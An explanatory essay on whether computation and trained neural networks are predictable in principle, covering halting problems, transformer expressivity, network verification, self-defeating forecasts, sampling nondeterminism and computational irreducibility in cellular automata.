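A stronger example is a machine that never halts, although this cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. These are the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics.

The simplest way to build such a machine is to have it search for a proof that it never stops. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a machine that lists the theorems of some theory and stops if it finds the theorem that it never stops. If it did stop, the theory would have proved a falsehood. So if the theory proves only truths, the machine runs forever and the theory cannot prove that it does.

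The smallest known example for ZF works slightly differently. It goes through all possible proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, there is no such proof, so the machine never halts. But if ZF could prove that the machine never halts, it could also prove its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can do that. So if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that the machine runs forever. (To rule out ZF falsely proving that the machine halts, we also have to assume that ZF is sound, meaning that it doesn't prove falsehoods about such things.)

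Yedidia and Aaronson published the first explicit machine of this kind in 2016. It had 7,910 states and relied on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a community-maintained page, lists the successors. The record stood at 432 states in August 2025, then fell four times in eleven days in October 2026, partly with the help of AI models. Vladimir Reshetnikov set the current record of 215 states on 21 October, with a formal verification that a computer can check. The real minimum may be much smaller. Aaronson conjectured that 20 states or fewer are enough for behaviour that ZF cannot settle.

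Some reasoners can predict even this machine. Most mathematicians believe that ZF is consistent, so they can confidently predict that the machine will never halt. They can also prove it in a stronger theory, such as ZF with an added axiom stating that ZF is consistent. The stronger theory will have an unprovable machine of its own, but that is a different machine. It is also easy to understand why the 215-state machine runs forever, since it searches for a contradiction in ZF and there isn't one.

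Conversely, people can have a good account of how a machine behaves without being able to tell whether it halts. Mathematicians have determined whether each machine with five states and two symbols halts, but the question remains open for some machines with six states. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge used an AI system to study 11 of these. The system found compact rules that each cover many steps at once, and proved them correct in Lean. No one yet knows whether any of the 11 machines halts.

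The rules resemble the one in the Collatz problem, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Applying that rule repeatedly to 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1, so a short description of each step may not be enough to determine where a process ends.

### Networks that always finish, and networks that might not

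None of this affects a fixed feedforward network, in which the numbers pass through each layer once. The number of multiplications is known in advance, so the computation always ends, and anyone who has the weights and the input can compute the output. The melanoma classifier is a network of this kind. D cannot be built as a feedforward network, because such a network cannot loop forever.

A recurrent network feeds some of its hidden values back into itself at the next step, so it can run for any length of time. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1992 that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine if its hidden values can have any number of digits. They stored the tape's contents in the digits of a fraction.

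For example, let each 1 on part of the tape become a 3 and each 0 become a 1, and read the result as digits after the point in base 4. The symbols 1, 0, 1 then become

$$q=\frac{3}{4}+\frac{1}{16}+\frac{3}{64}=\frac{55}{64}$$

The network reads the first symbol by computing 4q − 2 and replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Here 4q − 2 is about 1.44, so the result is 1, the correct symbol. The network then removes that symbol by computing 4q − 3 = 7/16, which is the code for 0, 1. Two such fractions, one for each side of the machine's current position, can encode the whole tape, and a fixed number of units can carry out the rules.

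The network stores each symbol as two binary digits of a fraction, so a 16-bit fraction can hold only eight symbols. Because no actual computer has unlimited precision, no actual recurrent network can simulate every Turing machine this way.

### How much memory does a transformer have?

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes a fixed amount of computation for a given length of text, but the model can also write intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, and use them in later steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews how this affects what transformers can compute. According to nearly all known results, transformers without a chain of thought can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. If the chain of thought can be unlimited, they can simulate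 any Turing machine, because the tokens can record the machine's state and the contents of its tape.

The results depend on what may grow without limit, which in some proofs is the precision of the numbers. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves Turing-completeness for the kind of attention (the operation that combines information from different places in the text) that real transformers use. But the precision required grows in proportion to the simulated running time, and the chain of thought can be exponentially longer than the original computation, according to a comparison in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026).

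Brösamle and Eckstein themselves let the network grow instead. For any limit on the number of steps, they can construct a transformer that simulates a given Turing machine up to that limit. Its depth and width grow only with the logarithm of the limit, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles them. The 16-bit numbers common in practice are precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. But these networks are built by hand, and Brösamle and Eckstein warn that a transformer may be able to represent a computation that it would struggle to learn through training.

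Another option is to keep the network and its numbers fixed and enlarge only the context window, the text that the model can use at once. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that this is enough for Turing completeness if the window is as long as the computation requires.

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot handle every input when input length is unlimited, even with a chain of thought. Consider the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, each of which has a different answer. Because the transformer uses rounded numbers, its codes for token positions eventually repeat and very small attention weights become zero, so it cannot answer all the sums correctly. This result is compatible with the previous one, though they seem opposed, because the two rest on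 different assumptions about attention, position codes and what may change with the length of the task.

Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues show that if one token changes in a text of length n, the final values in a transformer with L layers change by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where C is a constant for that transformer. This shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, but changing a single digit can change the answer to a sum. So no fixed transformer can do arithmetic of unlimited length while always preferring the right token by some fixed margin.

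An agent is a program that repeatedly runs a language model and lets it use tools and external memory. An agent avoids this limit by working on a small part of the task at a time. Qiao and colleagues prove that for any Turing machine, some agent can simulate it, even if the agent's transformers have fixed precision. So no algorithm can determine, for every such agent and every task, whether the agent will ever finish.

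This too requires unlimited memory, which no real agent has. A machine with 100 bits of memory, for example, has about 10³⁰ possible states. If it runs without chance or new input, each state determines the next, so once a state recurs the machine repeats the same cycle forever. Anyone who follows it for more steps than it has states will therefore know whether it ever halts. A machine with a gigabyte of memory has far more states, but the number is still finite, so the difficulty is only practical.

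### Checking every input of a finite network

Computing the output for one image does not show whether any other image of a certain kind will produce a wrong label. A greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take about 10⁹⁶³³⁰ forms. The question is decidable because a reasoner with unlimited finite computation could try them all, but people need a better method.

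Two cases are enough to show that the exclusive-or network's output never exceeds 1 when each input is between 0 and 1. The output is the sum of the inputs, s, when s is at most 1, and 2 − s when s is more than 1.

We can divide up larger networks of this type in the same way. Each unit either passes on its sum or returns 0, and once we fix which units do which, the whole network is a linear formula that standard methods can check. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ such patterns. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking properties of these networks is NP-complete, so a counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method of searching for one is feasible in the worst case. Most computer scientists believe that no feasible method exists, though nobody has proved it.

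Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified several properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 units, and so up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, but their program could rule out huge numbers of patterns without examining each one. Later programs first calculate a range of possible values for each unit, and split the problem into cases only where the ranges don't settle the answer. In the exclusive-or network, for instance, the first sum can never be negative, so a program can skip the negative case. By the mid-2020s α,β-CROWN, a leading program of this kind, could verify some image classifiers with millions of weights, typically showing that small changes to an image would not alter its label.

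Large language models are harder to verify partly because they have thousands of times as many weights. Another obstacle is that a property has to be stated exactly before anyone can verify it. "The label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent" is exact, but "the model never gives dangerous advice" is too vague to verify, even with a faster verifier.

### Claims that AI is unpredictable in principle

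Whether Turing's theorem makes AI unpredictable in principle depends on which question about AI we are asking. The theorem doesn't show that nobody can predict what a particular trained network will return for a particular input. A reasoner with enough time can compute that output from the weights, the input and the rules for choosing an output, at least if chance plays no part.

Suppose a regulator wants an algorithm that takes any AI agent with unlimited memory and correctly determines whether it will ever delete a certain file. The theorem shows that no such algorithm exists. This limit isn't specific to AI, because it also applies to ordinary programs written by hand.

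The regulator can still ask whether an agent will delete the file within its next million steps. This is decidable if the agent's inputs are known, because one can run it for a million steps and see. The regulator could also approve only agents that come with a proof that they never delete the file. Checking a proof is a finite task, so an inspector who can do it correctly can avoid approving any dangerous agent. But she will have to reject some harmless agents because nobody has found a proof for them.

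## Outputs that depend on the prediction or on chance

A program can defy prediction even if it always stops. Here is one with two lines:

```
read forecast        (0 or 1)
print 1 - forecast
```

A program can read a forecast of its own output and print the opposite, so that it prints 1 if the forecast is 0 and 0 if it is 1. No forecast that the program reads can then be right, however clever the person who made it. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses the same technique, but this program needs no loops or unlimited memory. A feedforward network with a single unit can do the same by multiplying the forecast by −1 and adding 1.

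Suppose Clara gives the program a forecast of 0 while David watches. David privately predicts 1 and is right. He can be right every time, although he knows nothing about the program that Clara doesn't. They both understand it as well as anyone could. They can say what output a different forecast would have produced and work back from any output to the forecast that led to it.

### Defying a forecast that nobody announces

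The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine could not completely predict its own future even if classical physics were true. Classical physics is usually considered deterministic, meaning that the laws and the state of the world at one time fix every later state. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) summarises his three arguments. In two of them, he argued that a machine cannot describe its own act of describing and cannot hold enough information about itself. In the other, he used Gödel's work to suggest that a machine could not predict whether it would later manage to answer a question about the consistency of the information it would have by then.

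Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a machine that returns an easily predicted error message whenever it receives a mathematical question of this kind. That seems right. Another of Popper's ideas is closer to the two-line program. On Takács's account of it in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, once a system has information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on what the predictor does, so the predictor has to predict itself.

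Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a person who wants above all to falsify any prediction of what he will choose. He has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what it implies, though nobody tells him the prediction. Suppose the information implies that he will turn left. He works this out and turns right, so the information implied something false. Scriven concludes that if the information is true, it implies no prediction of his choice. A lucky guess doesn't count, because the predictor could have no confidence in it. Scriven adds that a computer could do the same, since defying predictions is simple to program.

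He thinks the choice can still be explained, because something causes it and people can find out afterwards what it was. Leaving quantum effects aside, he holds that what humans and computers do can in principle be explained exactly, even where it can't be predicted. He also notes that somebody with n options can defy at most n − 1 predictors at once. If the options are left and right, and one person predicts left while another predicts right, one of them will be correct.

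The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a hidden premise in this argument. In their 1966 reply, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that the predictor and the defier must both have time to finish calculating. But how much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does. Suppose that each works by simulating the other, and that a simulation always takes more steps than the thing it simulates. If the predictor takes m steps and the defier takes n, both can finish only if

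$$m > n \quad\text{and}\quad n > m$$

which is impossible. If only the predictor finishes, the defier never learns what to avoid, and the prediction can succeed. If the predictor doesn't finish, he has to guess, but a predictor with more time might have succeeded.

Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor could meet a defier he can't predict. Scriven wanted to show that there is a single defier whom no predictor can predict, but this doesn't follow, just as Turing's proof doesn't imply that a single program defeats every algorithm. Letting the defier take as long as he likes doesn't help either. If the predictor may do so too, they could both go on calculating forever, and the defier would never make a choice to predict.

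This is a good reply to Scriven, but it doesn't affect the two-line program, which is given the forecast and so has nothing to work out. Rummens and Cuypers use this to repair the argument. The forecaster must write down 0 or 1 at a set time, and the program prints its digit at a later set time, after it has had time to read the forecast. The forecaster's speed then makes no difference. The repaired argument needs an extra premise, that the program gets to see the forecast.

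### Predicting the world from inside it

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish two kinds of predictability. A world is externally predictable if an observer outside it, who knows its laws and initial state, could work out everything that happens. It has embedded predictability if some part of it, such as a person or a computer, could do so. They hold that determinism guarantees external but not embedded predictability.

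Let U₀ be the initial state of a deterministic world, P the forecast that someone inside it writes down, and A the program's output. Both are physical events, so the initial state fixes them both:

$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0)$$

An outside observer makes a third statement, P\*, which is not an event in that world. Nothing prevents P\* from being equal to A. The forecaster inside needs P to equal A, but the world has already fixed both values, and they may differ. With the two-line program, A = 1 − P, so a correct forecast would have to satisfy

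$$P = 1 - P$$

The only solution is ½, and the forecaster has to write 0 or 1.

Suppose the forecaster habitually writes 0 whenever no forecast would be right. Then the program will print 1. Rummens and Cuypers remark that everybody, including the forecaster, can know this in advance. But she can't write it down as her forecast, because if she wrote 1 the program would print 0. So their example shows a limit on what she can announce more than on what she can know.

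The program would limit what she can know only if it responded to what she believes. A scanner could read her expectation from her brain at noon and pass it to the program, which would print 0 if she expected a 1 and 1 if she expected a 0. However intelligent she was, she couldn't have the right expectation at noon. But the output isn't opaque in principle, because a second later she could remember what she had expected and work out the output before it appeared. David could work it out too, if he could see the scanner's reading.

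We don't usually notice this problem because our forecasts rarely affect what we are forecasting. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, an astronomer's computer pulls very slightly on Jupiter while it calculates the planet's orbit, but she can safely ignore the pull. To remove every such influence, she would need what Popper called a "one-way membrane", which would let information out of the system but nothing back in.

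It may still seem strange that prediction can fail in a world where everything is fixed in advance. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) imagines Laplace's demon facing a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes whichever colour the demon didn't predict. If the demon knows the whole state of the world, it should be able to calculate which colour will flash, yet the box should be able to flash the other one.

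Part of Ismael's solution is that no inhabitant of a world can know its whole state. However many facts the demon collects about the past, there could always be something else that will interfere. Only the complete list of facts determines the future, and the demon can't learn from any single fact on the list that the list is complete. In relativity the difficulty is sharper, because no signal travels faster than light. Sunlight takes a little over eight minutes to reach us. If the Sun flared five minutes ago, nobody on Earth can know it yet, but the flare will affect the Earth about three minutes from now. Ismael also makes the stronger claim that events out of reach in this way have not, in any objective sense, already happened, but her argument depends only on the fact that nobody here can know about them.

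The forecast is also one of the causes of what it forecasts. Past events affect the colour only through the demon's prediction, so the demon would first have to predict its own prediction. The difficulty disappears if the demon keeps quiet or if somebody else supplies the forecast.

This second part explains Clara's failure. The first part explains why a deterministic world need not contain a being who can predict everything, but predicting the two-line program doesn't require one. David needs only the forecast and the two lines of code to predict its output, as long as nothing interferes with the machine. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos doubts that the paradox makes a deterministic universe fundamentally unpredictable, and David's success is one reason to share that doubt.

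Ismael also rejects Seth Lloyd's computational explanation. Lloyd argues that people can't foresee their own decisions because of the halting problem, and because in general no method is quicker than going through the decision itself. Ismael answers that a quicker method would not help, because anyone who had its result could still decide to do the opposite.

The physicist David Wolpert reached a similar limit without assuming determinism or any particular laws. In *Physical limits of inference* (2008) he defines an inference device by a setup and a yes-or-no conclusion, both features of the world that contains the device. The setup covers whatever one does to ask the device a question. Roughly, a device can infer a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setup guarantees the right conclusion. The definition doesn't involve time, so it covers remembering and observing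 as well as predicting.

Wolpert proves that every device has something it cannot infer. The simplest example is the opposite of its own conclusion. He also proves that two devices can't each infer the other if people can choose their setups independently. Write a and b for the two conclusions, each 0 or 1. If the first device can infer b, some setup makes a equal to b. If the second can infer a, it can also answer the question "is a equal to 0?", so some setup makes b equal to 1 − a. Choosing both setups together would give

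$$a = b \quad\text{and}\quad b = 1 - a$$

which no pair of digits satisfies. The second device is in effect the two-line program, and the first is a forecaster trying to match it. The premise about independent setups is essential. If choosing one setup always ruled out the other, no contradiction would arise. And the theorem allows one of the two devices to infer the other, so a fact that defeats one device may be easy for the next.

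### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Some forecasts help make themselves true. If we change the second line of the program so that it prints the forecast unaltered, every forecast comes true. Ismael describes a similar case, in which an oracle can't wrongly answer the question "What is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" She thinks our own decisions are like this. Other people may find it hard to predict what I will decide, but I can't be mistaken about it, because whatever I decide is what I decide.

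Most forecasts that affect people neither guarantee their own truth nor rule it out. Two papers of 1954 showed how a forecaster can allow for the effect: *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's share of the vote, and that the higher the forecast, the fewer of her supporters bother to turn out. Let the actual share be

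$$a = 0.8 - 0.6p$$

A forecast of 0.8 leads to a share of 0.32, and a forecast of 0.2 leads to 0.68. Both are badly wrong. But the pollster can look for a forecast that equals its own result:

$$p = 0.8 - 0.6p \;\Rightarrow\; 1.6p = 0.8 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.5$$

If the pollster publishes 0.5, the candidate gets half the vote. She could also find this number by trial and error before publishing anything. If she starts from 0.8 and uses each result as the next forecast, she gets 0.32, 0.608, 0.435 and so on, with each number 0.6 times as far from 0.5 as the one before.

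If the result never jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, at least one forecast must equal the result it produces, because a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low.

Scriven objected that voters' response to a forecast may well be discontinuous. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters desert her when they hear that she is going to win, so that she gets 46 per cent of the vote if the forecast is above 50 per cent and 54 per cent otherwise. Then no published forecast is right. He also observed that Simon's pollster succeeds because she knows how people would have voted without a forecast and how they respond to one, while the voters don't. A single rich voter determined to upset the forecast could pay for a poll of his own to find out.

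The two-line program has no correct forecast because it uses only 0 and 1, so its output cannot change gradually. If it could also use the numbers in between, a forecast of 0.5 would come true. Announcing a probability instead of a digit does not solve the problem, because, as Scriven noted, statistical forecasts are as easy to defy as any others. A programmer can write a program that prints 1 if the announced chance of a 1 is a half or less, and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster always announces 50 per cent, this program will print only ones.

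This does not prevent anyone from predicting a trained network's output for a fixed input. The problem arises only when the input includes the prediction. Whoever makes the prediction must then find one that the network's output will match, and there may be none.

### Random choices and unknown seeds

Language models can be unpredictable for a more ordinary reason. The network doesn't choose the next token itself. It gives every possible token a score, and a separate piece of software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

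$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the less likely tokens appear. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The first token's probability is about 73 per cent at a temperature of 1, about 88 per cent at 0.5, and more than 99.99 per cent at 0.1. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead.

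The random choices usually come from an ordinary algorithm called a pseudo-random number generator. It starts from a number called the seed and calculates each later number from the one before. A toy version might multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. From a seed of 7 it gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10, which look haphazard, though anyone who knows the rule and the seed can calculate them. The software's choice of token is therefore unpredictable only in practice, because a user who doesn't know the seed can't predict it but someone with access to the machine can.

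It would be different if the software took its random numbers from a quantum process, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. According to most versions of quantum theory, though not Bohmian mechanics, nothing earlier determines when the atom decays. A reasoner who knew everything that had happened so far would still not know which token was coming, so the token would be unpredictable in principle. The same reasoner could still calculate the probability of every token, and could understand how the network arrived at those probabilities if anyone could. A one-line program that prints a random quantum digit is just as unpredictable, even though it is easy to understand.

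### A thousand answers at temperature zero

A language model often produces different text from the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, a setting that should remove chance from its output. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

Rounding is part of the cause. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

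He and colleagues found that the main cause of this variation is the way servers group requests. A server saves time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums, so the scores for one user's prompt depend very slightly on how busy the server is. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one is ahead, and every later token then follows from a different text. Many engineers had blamed the parallel processors that run these networks, which can finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. But the operations in a typical run of a language model give identical digits when they are repeated on identical data.

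Horace He and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, generating 1,000 tokens for each answer. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

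They then rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size. When they repeated the experiment, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

The variation was therefore opaque in practice, not in principle. Users couldn't predict it because they didn't know what else the server was doing, but each sum followed fixed rules. Somebody with a full record of the batches could have reproduced all 80 answers, and better engineering removed the variation.

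The fix did not help explain why the network is more likely to output "Queens" than "New York City". But after it, anyone who had read the first answer could predict the next 999 word for word without knowing anything about the weights. A child can completely understand the two-line program, yet nobody can give it a correct prediction of its output. Unpredictability and opacity are therefore different, so showing that a trained network's output is hard or even impossible to predict does not show that the network is opaque in principle.

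## Processes with no faster calculation and no shorter description

A program can be hard to predict even if it always stops, uses no random numbers and never reads a forecast. It may need a huge number of steps, and there may be no quicker way to find the result than to run them.

People have found shortcuts for many long calculations. The formula for adding up whole numbers, for example, saves time because it gives the total sooner than adding would, and saves space because it replaces a list of a billion running totals with one line. But these savings don't always go together. Some processes can be described completely in a few words but seem to take just as long however one calculates them, while some lists are quick to consult even though nobody could write them any shorter.

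### Two rules for a row of cells

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update together in steps, each according to its own state and the states of its neighbours. The simplest automata have a single row of cells, each either live (1) or dead (0), and only adjacent cells count as neighbours. A cell and its two neighbours can form eight patterns. A rule gives the cell's next state for each pattern, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

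Under Rule 90, a cell becomes live if exactly one of its neighbours is live, and otherwise it is dead. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. If the left neighbour is dead, the cell becomes live when it or its right neighbour is live. If the left neighbour is live, the cell becomes live only when both of the others are dead. Starting from one live cell, the two rules give these rows:

| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
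|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 10100000101 | 11011110111 |

Every second cell in a row of Rule 90 is 0. Without those cells, row 5 is 1 1 0 0 1 1. The same digits come from the binomial coefficients for 5, which are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1, if we write 1 for each odd number and 0 for each even one. In general, entry k of row n, counting from 0, is

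$$\binom{n}{k} \bmod 2$$

Each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, and a sum is odd when exactly one of the two numbers is odd, which is the same rule as Rule 90. Entry k of row n, counting from 0, is odd when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in n. Since 5 is 101 in binary, the odd entries in row 5 are 0, 1, 4 and 5 (000, 001, 100 and 101). Finding a cell in row 1,000,000 this way means comparing 20 binary digits, while running the automaton that far takes about a trillion updates.

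Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 30. Parts of its pattern are regular, and *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* gives results up to row 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, for the 121 rightmost diagonals that contain live cells. The middle is much harder, and nobody has found a formula for the centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. According to MathWorld, Jen proved in 1990 that two adjacent columns taken together never settle into a repeating cycle, but that doesn't rule out a cycle in the centre column alone.

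In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the automaton's centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether 0 and 1 are equally common in it in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell always takes at least about n steps of computation. Running the automaton takes about n² updates, so a much faster method could exist even if the answer to the third question is yes.

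### When there is no quicker way

Wolfram proposed in the 1980s that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their nth state is to go through all the earlier ones. The proposal is attractive but hard to state exactly. For example, a program could run Rule 30 with every 0 and 1 swapped, then swap the answer back at the end. It would never go through Rule 30's own states, but it wouldn't be a shortcut.

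Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that the fastest program for any single outcome is one that just prints it, so the definition of computational irreducibility has to be about programs that work for every n. They also distinguish between finding the nth value faster than by working through the list and finding it without the earlier values. The digits of π, which Wolfram compares with Rule 30's centre column, show the difference. A formula that Simon Plouffe found in 1995 gives a distant binary digit of π without the digits before it, but using it takes almost as much work as finding them all.

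Zwirn and Delahaye's definition allows for small detours. Let T(n) be the time that the best step-by-step program needs to work through f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). Another program follows approximately the same path if it produces a series of notes in order, from which a fixed procedure can recover f(1), f(2) and the rest. Recovering the nth value must take a time F(n) that becomes negligible compared with the average time per value:

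$$\frac{F(n)}{T(n)/n} \to 0$$

The function f is irreducible if every program that computes it for all n follows approximately this path.

They then prove that nobody can compute an irreducible function substantially faster than by working through the list. Take any program that computes the function. By definition, it produces the notes along the way, so we can modify it to pause at each one and recover the corresponding value. The modified program works through the whole list, so it can't be substantially faster than the best program that does so. Since the pauses add a negligible amount of time in total, the original program can't be either.

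The definition works reasonably well for a single column but is too strict for whole rows. Row n of Rule 30 can have 2n + 1 cells, and the average time per row is roughly proportional to n. If a program runs the rule with 0s and 1s swapped, swapping a row back therefore takes longer than the definition allows, so the program would count as taking a different path. Rule 30's rows would then fail to be irreducible for a trivial reason.

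It is also unclear which functions satisfy the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye's candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110 and the powers of 2 written in base 10. The powers of 2 are a poor candidate. Squaring 2 ten times in succession gives 2¹⁰²⁴ and skips 1,013 of the powers in between. With fast multiplication methods, this soon becomes faster than doubling one step at a time. In base 2 the calculation is trivial, because 2ⁿ is just 1 followed by n zeros. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) mentions a finding by Reisinger and colleagues that irreducibility seems to depend on how a problem is represented.

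Computer scientists have proved that some computations can't be sped up much. For example, some functions can be computed in about n² log² n steps but not in n². It follows that nobody can greatly speed up a universal machine, which runs whatever program it receives. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. This limits shortcuts that work for every starting row, but there could still be a shortcut for the row with a single live cell. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, says that even the existence of irreducible functions, as he defines them, is an open problem. So Rule 30 may well be irreducible, but nobody has proved it.

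### Patterns in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway devised a cellular automaton called the Game of Life, which uses a square grid where each cell has eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and any other live cell dies.

In Conway's Game of Life, a row of three live cells is easy to follow. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, the end cells have one each and die, and the cells above and below the middle become live. The row therefore turns into a column, then back into a row. But the R-pentomino, a pattern of five cells, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and nothing about its shape suggests this. Whether a starting pattern ever dies out is undecidable in general.

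People knew the complete rules of the Game of Life for more than fifty years before they had found patterns that repeat at every possible period, meaning the number of steps a pattern takes to repeat. Quanta Magazine's *Math's 'Game of Life' Reveals Long-Sought Repeating Patterns* (2024) describes how Bill Gosper, who later discovered 17 repeating patterns, spent days watching the game and thought no pattern could repeat every five steps, but somebody found one in 1971. The last missing periods were 19 and 41, and Maia Karpovich and six colleagues announced patterns for both in December 2023. Beisbart uses the game to show that a simulation can be opaque even when its states and rules are very simple, because people still find it hard to understand how the outcomes arise.

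The philosopher Mark Bedau calls such outcomes weakly emergent. *Weak Emergence*, his 1997 paper, defines a large-scale property as weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale facts and rules but can be derived from them only by simulation. One example is the glider gun, a pattern that produces a small moving pattern, called a glider, every 30 steps. The emergence is only "weak" because nothing besides the cells and their rules makes the gun work, whereas some British philosophers a century ago believed that new forces appear in complicated things.

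Whether something is weakly emergent depends on what has to be derived and what it is derived from. Someone who knows only the rules may need a simulation to discover the glider gun. Once she has found it, she can make other predictions without running a simulation. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 3,000 steps the gun will have produced about 100 gliders, and the first will be about 750 cells away if nothing is in its way.

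### Ignoring the small details

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for such large-scale predictions systematically. In 2004 they divided the row of an automaton into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a simpler rule that these large cells obey. If F is the original rule, C replaces blocks with cells, and G is the new rule, then for blocks of three cells they needed

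$$C(F^3(x)) = G(C(x))$$

for every row x. In words, running the automaton for three steps and then ignoring the details must give the same result as ignoring the details first and running the new rule once.

Rule 146 is an example. A cell becomes live if it and both neighbours are live, or if it is dead and exactly one neighbour is live. The rows it produces look irregular, but trying all the possibilities shows that three live cells side by side can only come from five live cells side by side. So if we divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block full when all its cells are live, a block will be full three steps from now only if it and the blocks on both sides are full now. A stretch of 30 full blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three steps, and none of them is left after 45 steps. We can predict this without following any individual cell.

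Israeli and Goldenfeld also found large-scale rules of this kind for automata they took to be irreducible, including Rule 110. So even if no shortcut gives every detail, one may still answer the question somebody has. For much the same reason, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

The prediction may not be very informative, though. Once no full blocks remain in Rule 146, the large-scale rule correctly predicts that none will ever appear again, but individual cells may keep changing in complicated ways. Such a rule helps only if it keeps the features that interest us.

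### Running a copy, quickly or slowly

Someone can predict an irreducible process, in the ordinary sense, by running a copy of it on a faster computer and announcing the outcome first. When Zwirn and Delahaye call irreducible processes unpredictable, they are comparing numbers of steps and ignoring the speed of the machine. Irreducibility is therefore no obstacle to a reasoner with unlimited finite computation, who can carry out all the steps at once. It matters to people because they often can't wait for the result, and because a process already running on the fastest computer can't be copied onto a faster one.

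Running a copy of a process lets us predict what the process will do, but it doesn't explain why. Similarly, anyone who saw the first of Horace He's thousand identical answers could predict the rest without learning the reason for them. The complaint that running a copy is just watching the process twice therefore has some merit, but it concerns understanding rather than prediction.

In a 2004 passage that Durán quotes in *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, Humphreys wrote that an irreducible process would become epistemically transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine every step. He concluded that practical constraints, mainly the need for speed, are the root cause of all epistemic opacity in computational science.

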